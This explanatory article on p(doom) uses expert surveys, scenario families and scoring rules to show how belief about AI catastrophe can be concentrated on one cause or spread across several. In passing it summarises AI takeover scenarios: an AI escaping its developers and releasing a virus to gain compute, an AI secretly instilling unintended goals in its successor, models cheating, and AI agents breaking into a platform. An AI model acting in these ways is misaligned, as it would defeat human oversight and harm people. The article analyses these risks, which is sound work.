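# Calibration and the spread of belief over AI catastrophe scenarios

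## What does it mean to spread belief over the ways AI could cause a catastrophe?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often state them as probabilities. The best known is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and by late 2026 it had moved from specialist forums into ordinary news. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) cites two examples. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

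Two people can give the same probability of an AI catastrophe and disagree about how it would happen. One may put most of that probability on a single scenario, such as AI systems escaping human control. The other may spread it over many scenarios, none much more likely than the rest. The difference affects what would surprise each of them, how they should respond to news, and which precautions they should want. The terms used to describe it come mostly from probability theory and weather forecasting.

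### Credences, outcomes and scenarios

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2, or 20%, in rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. People can have credences about things that have never happened, since a credence doesn't require a record of similar events. If a forecaster lists outcomes of which exactly one will occur, that list is her outcome space, and her credences in the outcomes must add up to 1.

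Real lists of AI risks seldom meet the "exactly one" condition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds where participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. Assuming that nobody adopts new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%. The total can correctly exceed 100% because the categories overlap and because two separate catastrophes could happen in the same five years. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The overlap matters little for ranking risks, which was the purpose of the study, but it leaves the overall chance of catastrophe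 almost undetermined. The list alone shows only that this chance is somewhere between 21.5%, the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities, and 100%.

A scenario is a specific sequence of events leading to an outcome. Climate scientists use the word in much the same way, and the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, warns in its *Glossary S* that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A scenario becomes part of a forecast only when somebody attaches a probability to it. A scenario family is a group of scenarios that share a main cause. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* also groups its 40 scenarios into families, each built on one storyline about population, economy, technology and policy.

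Loss of control is a family of scenarios in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. Scenarios within this family can vary widely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) summarizes two well-known examples that share almost no events. In the first, from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In the second, called *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build the next, until one of them secretly gives its successor goals that its makers never wanted.

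### Three questions inside one figure

A bare p(doom) runs together whether a catastrophe happens, how severe it is and what causes it.

Even a forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe needs more than a percentage. Harford borrows a rule from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, that a usable forecast names a measurable event and a deadline. The deadline can change the answer a great deal. Harford reports that AI systems forecasting for a project Tetlock is part of put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030, and below 5% by 2050. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people seldom specify what they assume about the response to the risk. Someone's p(doom) might be far lower if they assume effective worldwide regulation than if they assume nobody does anything.

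Differing definitions of severity cause at least as much confusion. Saeri and colleagues count either more than a million deaths or financial losses above 100 billion US dollars as catastrophic, though such losses need not involve any deaths. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future where AI systems hold political power but people remain fairly free in their own lives, and they look only a few thousand years ahead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that prominent texts use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably or without defining them, and proposes keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. Readers differ too. In *quick polls on agi doom*, a forum survey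 with only 21 responses to the question, about 80% did not count humanity's loss of power to AI as doom.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that the stricter the definition of doom, the lower its probability. Every event that kills a billion people also kills a million, so an event that kills at least a billion can't be more likely than one that kills at least a million. Forecasters can make severity clear by giving several exceedance probabilities, each the probability that harm reaches at least a given size.

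That leaves the cause. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show that one figure can rest on incompatible pictures of the future even among people who worry only about AI taking over. They divide the path to doom into steps:

- p₁ is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives at all.
- p₂ is the probability that such AI then takes over the main decisions in society.
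- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that, if its goals start out well, it cannot correct them when they later go wrong.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability of doom from AI takeover as p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the probability that the AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that the takeover goes badly from the start, and p₄ that it goes badly later if it doesn't at the start. In one of their illustrations, someone who professes to know nothing sets all four to 0.5, which gives about 19%. In another, p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, which gives about 20%. The first person gives even odds that the technology never arrives, while the second is certain that it will and gives a 70% chance that people stay in charge of it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that scenarios with the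 same p(doom) "are not equivalent", since they imply different economic growth and human welfare. Including misuse by people, or a slow accumulation of smaller failures, would add many more ways to arrive at 20%.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% probability should happen. Sharpness is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability, regardless of the outcome.

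In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster studies the clouds. On 20 mornings he says 80%, and it rains on 16 of those days. On the other 80 mornings he says 5%, and it rains on 4. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones. A third forecaster only ever says 0% or 100%, and is often wrong. His forecasts are as sharp as possible, but they are the worst guide of the three. *Forecast verification*, a guide to assessing weather forecasts, notes that a forecast that merely repeats the long-run climate has no sharpness, and that a sharp forecast can still be wrong.

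*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that a calibration check can fail to distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, a computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the day's outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the state and issued exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and issued the same curve every time, with twice the variance of the ideal forecaster's. Both passed a standard check of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, because it depends only on the forecasts,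 while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

Calibration is hard to check for forecasts of AI catastrophe because it shows up only over many forecasts, and a catastrophe that ends or transforms civilization happens at most once. Dividing belief evenly over the causes of such a catastrophe also differs from forecasting a 20% chance of rain every morning, because the 20% is based on years of wet and dry days. The even division is not based on any record and may be badly wrong.

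### Two forecasters who both give 20%

Suppose two forecasters have settled on a definition of catastrophe and a deadline, and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They also agree on five families of causes, adapted from a list by Barak:

- **Loss of control**, as in the stories of Sable and *AI 2027*.
- **Misuse**, where people use AI to do mass harm, for instance with an engineered pathogen.
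- **Concentration of power**, where a few people use AI to take control of a country that was a democracy.
- **Geopolitical shift**, where AI allows authoritarian states to dominate democratic ones.
- **No single cause**, where many lesser failures combine.

Barak says that the families can overlap, so the two forecasters add a rule: each catastrophe belongs to the family of its main cause. If terrorists use AI to make a pathogen and a small group seizes power in the panic, the pathogen decides the matter and the case counts as misuse. With "no catastrophe" as a sixth outcome, exactly one item on the list will occur. (The example supposes that the five families cover everything. A careful forecaster would also keep a catch-all, some probability reserved for causes that nobody has listed.)

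The first forecaster makes a concentrated forecast, which puts most of its probability on one scenario or family. She thinks that if a catastrophe happens, it is 80% likely to be loss of control and 5% likely to come from each of the other four families. The second makes a spread forecast, which divides its probability over many scenarios or families. He gives each of the five families 20%. These numbers are invented. Multiplying each family's share by the 20% chance of a catastrophe gives the overall probability of a catastrophe from that family.

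| Outcome | Concentrated: share of catastrophes | Concentrated: overall | Spread: share of catastrophes | Spread: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 80% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Misuse | 5% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Concentration of power | 5% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Geopolitical shift | 5% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| No single cause | 5% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| No catastrophe | – | 80% | – | 80% |

The two give the same p(doom), but she thinks loss of control is four times as likely as he does, and he thinks each of the other four causes is four times as likely as she does. Anyone who asks them only for p(doom) may well conclude that they agree.

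### Concentration is not pessimism

The concentrated forecaster is not necessarily the more alarmed of the two. The probability of a family is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by that family's share of catastrophes, and a forecaster can set either number without changing the other. Someone who put catastrophe at 90% and divided it evenly among the families would be spread and very worried. They would give loss of control 18%, more than the concentrated forecaster's 16%. Someone who put catastrophe at 1% and kept the 80% share for loss of control would be concentrated and hardly worried, with a credence of 0.8% in that family.

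Someone can think one kind of catastrophe is the most likely without expecting a catastrophe. Barak, for example, guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will be through the family of scenarios with no single cause, which he calls a "hot mess". But he calls himself an optimist and thinks it more likely than not that things will go well.

People who consider an AI catastrophe likely sometimes also put most of that probability on one cause. A person convinced that any sufficiently powerful AI will seize control has grounds for both beliefs. The high probability comes from that conviction, not from the focus on a single cause. A person who found the same mechanism plausible but expected engineers to fix it in time would still put most of their probability of catastrophe on that cause, while thinking catastrophe unlikely overall.

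### Why the division matters for precautions

Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate and still unhelpful, because they had not considered whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. An accurate p(doom) could be just as unhelpful, because different causes of catastrophe can require opposite precautions.

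Barak describes one such conflict. Fear of misuse or loss of control is a reason to restrict the most capable AI to governments and trusted firms, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to distribute it widely and make governments' use of it more transparent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, identify another conflict within technical alignment work. Alignment, in their sense, means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. A very powerful system that isn't aligned might take control from people, but one that is aligned will serve whoever commands it, including someone who wants to subjugate everyone else. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

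Suppose a technique halves the probability of loss of control but doubles the probabilities of misuse and of concentration of power (again, invented figures). For the concentrated forecaster, loss of control falls from 16% to 8%, misuse and concentration of power each rise from 1% to 2%, and the total risk falls from 20% to 14%. For the spread forecaster, loss of control falls from 4% to 2%, misuse and concentration of power each rise from 4% to 8%, and the total rises from 20% to 26%. The concentrated forecaster should want the technique adopted and the spread forecaster should oppose it, even though they started from the same p(doom) and agree about everything the technique does.

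Some precautions don't divide the forecasters like this. Barak also recommends better monitoring of DNA synthesis, so that a would-be attacker with expert advice from an AI still can't easily obtain a pathogen. This makes misuse less likely without obviously raising the risk from the other four families. Both forecasters can support it, though he has four times as much reason to.

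## How do current forecasts divide probability by severity and by cause?

Several groups now publish forecasts of AI harm that give more than a single p(doom). Most of these forecasts divide probability by severity. Fewer divide it by cause, and those that do often list causes that overlap.

### From thresholds to a distribution

If a forecaster gives exceedance probabilities (the chances that harm reaches at least a given size) for several thresholds, the differences between successive probabilities give a severity distribution. For harm of size H and thresholds a < b, P(a ≤ H < b) = P(H ≥ a) − P(H ≥ b).

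The two forecasters both give an AI catastrophe a 20% probability, but one assigns most of it to loss of control and the other splits it evenly across five families of causes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a catastrophe is anything at least as bad as a million deaths, so the end of democracy can qualify. The example also adds one less severe level and one more severe level.

| Harm at least as bad as | Concentrated forecaster | Spread forecaster |
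|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 60% | 60% |
| 1 million deaths | 20% | 20% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | 8% | 3% |

Both forecasters leave 40% for harm below the lowest rung, including no harm at all, and 60 − 20 = 40% for harm between the lowest rung and the middle one. They divide the remaining 20% differently. She gives 12% to catastrophes short of the top rung and 8% to those that reach it, while he gives 17% and 3%. The probabilities on a ladder can never increase as the thresholds rise.

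### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the survey and also asks the general public and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, many of the same questions. The ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes, and the results are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

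The lowest severity level was a single AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert (the one in the middle when all the answers are ranked) gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031.

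The most severe outcome was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The institute asked for this forecast under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

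In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the source of the AI-made forecasts that Harford cites, several leading AI models repeat the exercise every week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the median of four models' answers on 10 September, along with the forecasts LEAP's experts made without assuming any particular speed of progress.

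| AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute says rapid progress increases risk fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

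The models are more worried than the experts. Their 6% for 2050 is three times the experts' figure, and higher even than what the experts gave for a world of rapid progress. Part of the gap may come from timing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face after the experts had answered and before the models did. The models also disagree among themselves, with answers for 2050 that run from 1.5% to 7.5%. (Harford reports "less than 5 per cent" for the same year. The weekly reruns may explain the difference.)

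The experts' probabilities fall very slowly as severity rises. They give a 62% chance by 2050 of a disaster that kills at least 50 people, and a 2% chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The death toll is 16 million times larger, but the probability is only 31 times smaller. If the decline were steady, each tenfold increase in deaths would divide the probability by about 1.6, and a disaster with at least a million deaths would get roughly 8%. No expert gave that 8% figure, which comes from drawing a straight line between the two estimates on logarithmic axes. Because the probability shrinks by well under half each time the toll grows tenfold, the rarest and largest disasters account for nearly all the expected deaths.

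The two figures in that calculation aren't quite points on one curve. The lower threshold concerns a single event and can be met by financial damage with no deaths, while the upper one counts only deaths and lets them accumulate over five years. The figures are also medians from separate questions, so the difference between them need not match a typical forecaster's probability of harm between the two thresholds. Suppose three people give the lower threshold 10%, 50% and 60%, and the upper threshold 1%, 2% and 40%. The medians are 50% and 2%, a difference of 48 percentage points, but the three people's own figures for harm in between are 9%, 48% and 20%, with a median of 20%.

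### How many dollars equal a death?

Most of these thresholds can be met through either deaths or financial damage, but the amount of damage treated as equivalent to a death varies enormously. LEAP's $100 billion threshold is very high relative to its threshold of 50 deaths. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a paper that pairs the same number of deaths (or serious injuries) with only $1 billion of damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an older comparison of prediction platforms, begins its series of thresholds with a Manifold question that counts each death as $10 million.

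| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study of Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| One of the rungs in AIRO (Forecasting Research Institute) | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Lowest rung in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Major incident in Casper's paper (Harvard Gazette) | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
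| Harm event in LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

LEAP's threshold is much easier to reach through deaths than through economic damage. The crash of one large airliner would be enough if AI caused it, though the damage would be far below $100 billion. The Delphi study's threshold is easier to reach through economic damage, since an attack on payment systems could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. That attack would get the same label as a pandemic with over a million deaths. So although both studies use a $100 billion figure, LEAP's 62% is mostly a forecast about deaths, while the Delphi figures may be largely about money.

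AIRO's ladder is the most systematic of these. Harford describes it as running from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. It has separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI systems act against their users' intentions. The designers count only deaths at the top rung, but below it they also convert illness and economic damage into equivalent deaths at a fixed rate. Harford sees an advantage in the low rungs because people can observe small losses and may learn from them about large ones. How much they learn depends on whether large disasters have the same causes as small ones. For example, people could learn a good deal about larger frauds from a decade of data on AI-assisted fraud, but little about whether AI systems might seize power.

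Some harms don't fit naturally on a severity scale based on deaths and dollars. AIRO includes a separate question on whether AI will disempower humanity. LEAP includes one on democracy, and the probabilities given there are far higher than those for mass death. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

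### One hundred points for each of 24 risks

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a severity distribution for each risk within their expertise. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely the risk was to cause each level between 2025 and 2030. "Substantial" meant up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, and "severe" meant up to a million deaths. The experts answered once assuming that nobody adds safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. MIT FutureTech publishes the question wording with a chart of the answers. These are the five risks with the highest average severity.

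| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The top three risks have the same average severity, but competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) has a noticeably lower chance of catastrophe. The experts put more of its probability in the middle of the severity scale. The average doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to ask for the whole distribution. The experts expected precautions to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but even with precautions they gave each one at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

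These probabilities are much higher than LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gave a 0.3% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, while the Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone over about the same period. Saeri and colleagues point to their lower threshold of a million deaths, against roughly 800 million in earlier forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The answer format could also raise the figures, because someone with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly would put 20 of them on "catastrophic", close to the highest figure in the study. The panel as a whole didn't split its points evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3, but some members may have.

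The money threshold probably inflates the figures too, because losses can add up without any single disaster. One panelist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, complained that 200 graphic designers losing a year's pay of $50,000 would already do more than a million dollars of harm, even if everyone else benefited. At that rate, two million people losing a year's pay makes $100 billion, the catastrophic level. Cybercrime losses could also reach that level. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion of them in 2025, and LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026, rising to $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. Over five years that comes to well over $100 billion, though only part of it would be due to AI, and most people who speak of an AI catastrophe don't mean a gradual rise in fraud.

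Since the 24 risks overlap, their probabilities can't be added. Multiplying the chances of escaping each risk would work only if the risks were independent, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely correlated. Under competitive dynamics, for example, a race does its damage largely by making developers release unsafe systems, so a catastrophe that began with a race would usually count under another heading too. Treating 18 risks with a 10% chance of catastrophe each as independent would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe, a probability that Saeri and colleagues say they never asked for.

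### Causes change with the size of the harm

LEAP's forecasters also said what they expect to cause a harm event of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-enabled military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. This ranking reflects how often forecasters named each cause and doesn't include probabilities.

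The ranking is quite unlike most discussions of p(doom) because loss of control isn't among the leading causes, and most of the list consists of familiar kinds of accidents and attacks. The panel may still take loss of control seriously as a cause of larger disasters. A faulty control system in a power grid could easily kill 50 people, but it's hard to see how it could kill 800 million. A ranking of causes is only meaningful for a given size of harm, since the most likely cause of an event just above a low threshold may be nearly irrelevant at a high one.

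Saeri and colleagues asked their whole panel which three of the 24 risks worried them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The rankings for concern and severity sometimes differed. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth in concern and twentieth in severity.

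A group's average forecast can be spread across families when no member's forecast is, so individual forecasts are needed to learn how each expert divides their belief. If five people each put 80% of their probability of catastrophe on one family and 5% on each of the other four, and each favours a different family, then every family gets an average of (80 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 20%. This is the same even split that a spread forecaster would give, although none of the five holds that view.

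### Barak's guess that no single cause will be to blame

Barak, for one, favours the "hot mess" scenario, in which many failures combine. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he compares it to the First World War. Nobody intended a four-year global conflict, but several structural tensions and one immediate trigger produced it.

He sketches how this might go with AI. People blame AI for heavy job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but far from catastrophic, and the US government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other's hidden systems until one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Misuse, inequality and rivalry between states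 all play a part, and none would have been enough alone.

Barak's guess is appealing partly because there are reasons to doubt the alternatives. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. He finds a gradual loss of control more realistic than a sudden one, but thinks current models misread their instructions or cheat without secretly pursuing goals of their own. He also expects warning signs before that changes. His essay ranks one family of scenarios first but leaves the rest of the division open, because he does not put a number on any of them.

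How much probability the "hot mess" should get depends heavily on the rule for assigning causes. Barak lets his families overlap and describes this one as both "none of the above" and "all of the above". That merges combinations of known dangers with dangers nobody has listed, but a forecaster would want to separate them and put the unlisted dangers in a catch-all. The rule from the running example assigns each catastrophe to the family of its main cause. Under that rule, someone would have to decide whether geopolitics was the main cause of the war in Barak's sketch, and two people who agreed on every event could still classify it differently.

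### Christiano's numbers from 2023 and 2026

Paul Christiano has given a more detailed breakdown than most. He helped invent a key technique for training AI models from human feedback, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2023 he published separate probabilities for three things that people often call doom:

- 22% for an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for AI systems that people build, and 7 for still smarter systems that those AIs build in turn.
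- 20% for the death of most people within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 of those points to a takeover.
- 46% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future in some way within the same ten years.

The three outcomes overlap, but subtraction gives a list of outcomes of which exactly one will occur. Doing so means counting every takeover and every mass death as a ruined future, and ignoring the small chance of a takeover after the ten years.

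| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, most people die | 11% |
| Takeover, most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, most people die | 9% |
| Ruin of some other kind | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Anyone who quotes 20%, 22% or 46% as "Christiano's p(doom)" can therefore be correct. Takeover accounts for slightly less than half of the 46%, and the other 24 points are for disasters in which AI never seizes control. This split may surprise people who know him mainly for his warnings about takeover. He asked readers not to rely on the exact figures, which he said deserved about half a significant digit, and he said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

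By 2026 he sounded much more alarmed. When he joined the foundation's board, he published a statement, which Raj quotes at length in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expected people to lose control of superintelligent AI permanently if they built it without better alignment, and said that most people could die as a result. The quoted passages contain no percentages, but he gave a figure in his public lectures in November. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies, but the published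 summary gives no number for that case.

The 22% was his overall estimate and took into account whatever people would do to prevent a takeover. The later 50% assumes that they do very little, so the two figures don't show a rise in the same estimate. In 2023 he had also answered a similar question, giving a probability of about 50% that the systems people build would take over if nobody made any effort to avoid it. His estimate for a reckless world has therefore barely moved in three years. He has clearly changed his view of how soon the danger will come, and perhaps of how far people can be trusted to avoid recklessness.

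### From causes to severity

Christiano divides his forecast by both cause and severity. In his 2023 numbers, most people die in half of AI takeovers and in 38% of the cases where humanity is ruined without one (9 of 24 percentage points). Because these rates are close, shifting probability from one kind of ruin to the other would hardly change his forecast of mass death.

Such a shift matters a great deal to someone who thinks loss of control is far deadlier than other causes. The probability of reaching a given rung is the sum, over all causes, of the probability of a catastrophe from that cause times the chance that it gets that far. Suppose the concentrated and the spread forecaster agree that a loss of control would have a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and that a catastrophe from any other family would have a 5% chance. The concentrated forecaster gives loss of control 16%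 and the other four families 4% together, so her probability for the top rung is 16% × 0.5 + 4% × 0.05 = 8.2%. The spread forecaster gives them 4% and 16%, so his is 4% × 0.5 + 16% × 0.05 = 2.8%. These round to the 8% and 3% at the top of their ladders. She thinks mass death is about three times as likely as he does, even though they agree on the chance of a catastrophe and on how deadly each kind would be.

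## When does a concentrated forecast score better than a spread one?

The concentrated forecaster and the spread forecaster both give an AI catastrophe a 20% chance. The concentrated forecaster assigns 80% of that chance to loss of control and 5% to each of the other four families of causes, while the spread forecaster assigns 20% of it to each of the five. If a catastrophe happened and somebody could establish its main cause, one forecast would prove better than the other. A scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, measures how much better.

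### Surprise in bits

The most natural such number is surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened:

surprise = −log₂ p

A forecaster's logarithmic score is her total or average surprise over a set of questions, measured in bits, and the lowest score is best. An event she gave 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, one she gave 25% carries 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. An event she was certain of carries none.

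A forecaster's surprise at a chain of events is the sum of the surprises at each step. Suppose loss of control causes a catastrophe. The concentrated forecaster gave that outcome 16%, so her surprise is 2.64 bits, with 2.32 from the catastrophe and 0.32 from its cause. The spread forecaster gave it 4%, so his surprise is 4.64 bits, with 2.32 from the catastrophe and 2.32 from its cause. Both are equally surprised by the catastrophe, so their scores differ only because of their surprise at the cause.

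| Main cause of the catastrophe | Concentrated forecaster | Spread forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Any one of the other four families | 4.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

The forecaster who concentrates on loss of control scores 2 bits better than the one who spreads belief across scenarios if loss of control causes the catastrophe, and 2 bits worse if anything else does. If no catastrophe happens, each loses 0.32 bits, because both gave that outcome 80%.

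The main alternative is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It adds up the squared differences between each outcome's probability and its result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are again better. If loss of control causes the catastrophe, she scores (0.8 − 1)² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.05 and he scores 0.80. If another family does, she scores 1.55 and he still scores 0.80.

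The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. If no catastrophe happens, the concentrated forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.066 across all six outcomes and the spread forecaster gets 0.048. Lower is better, so the spread forecaster wins, although both gave 80% to what happened. This is because squaring makes one 16% error add more to the score than five 4% errors.

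### Why honesty pays

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real credence. Take someone whose credence in an event is p and who announces x instead. Her expected surprise is

−p log₂ x − (1 − p) log₂(1 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), and the only solution is x = p. The curve bends upwards on both sides of that point, so it is a minimum. For the Brier score, counting only the one event, the expected penalty is

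p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't do anything about the second term, and the first is zero only when x = p.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward forecasters for reporting their actual credence. Suppose the penalty were the unsquared distance between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If someone with a credence of 80% announced a probability of x, her expected penalty would be 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x = 0.8 − 0.6x, which is lowest at x = 1. She would do best to announce 100%, even though she isn't certain.

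With more than two outcomes, the expected penalty for announcing probabilities xᵢ when one believes pᵢ is the sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/xᵢ), which is never negative and is zero only if the two lists match. Two honest forecasters who disagree will therefore each expect to score better than the other. By her own credences, the concentrated forecaster expects 1.12 bits of surprise about the cause for herself and 2.32 for the spread forecaster. By his credences, he expects 2.32 bits for himself and 3.52 for her, so each expects to lead by 1.2 bits.

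### The break-even point

Suppose an onlooker thinks that a catastrophe, if it comes, has probability q of being a loss of control. The onlooker expects the concentrated forecaster's surprise to be 0.32q + 4.32(1 − q) = 4.32 − 4q, while the spread forecaster's is 2.32 whatever happens. The two are equal at q = ½. Concentration wins on average only if loss of control would be the cause more than half the time. (The Brier score gives the same answer, since 1.55 − 1.5q = 0.80 also has the solution q = ½.)

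The concentrated forecaster can score better than the spread forecaster even if her 80% is too high. If the correct figure is 60%, with 10% for each of the other families, her expected surprise is 1.92 bits, which is still lower than his. Someone who stated the correct figures would expect 1.77 bits.

A forecaster who concentrates her belief on the most likely cause can still score worse than one who spreads his evenly. If the correct probability is 40% for loss of control and 15% for each of the other causes, her expected surprise is 2.72 bits, which is higher than his.

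The threshold rises as the forecast gets more extreme. If she had given loss of control 98% and the others 0.5% each, she would score 2.3 bits more than the spread forecaster when right and 5.3 bits less when wrong. She would break even only if loss of control were the cause about 70% of the time.

None of this requires a long run of catastrophes, because q can be somebody's credence instead of a frequency.

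### What averaging the forecasts costs

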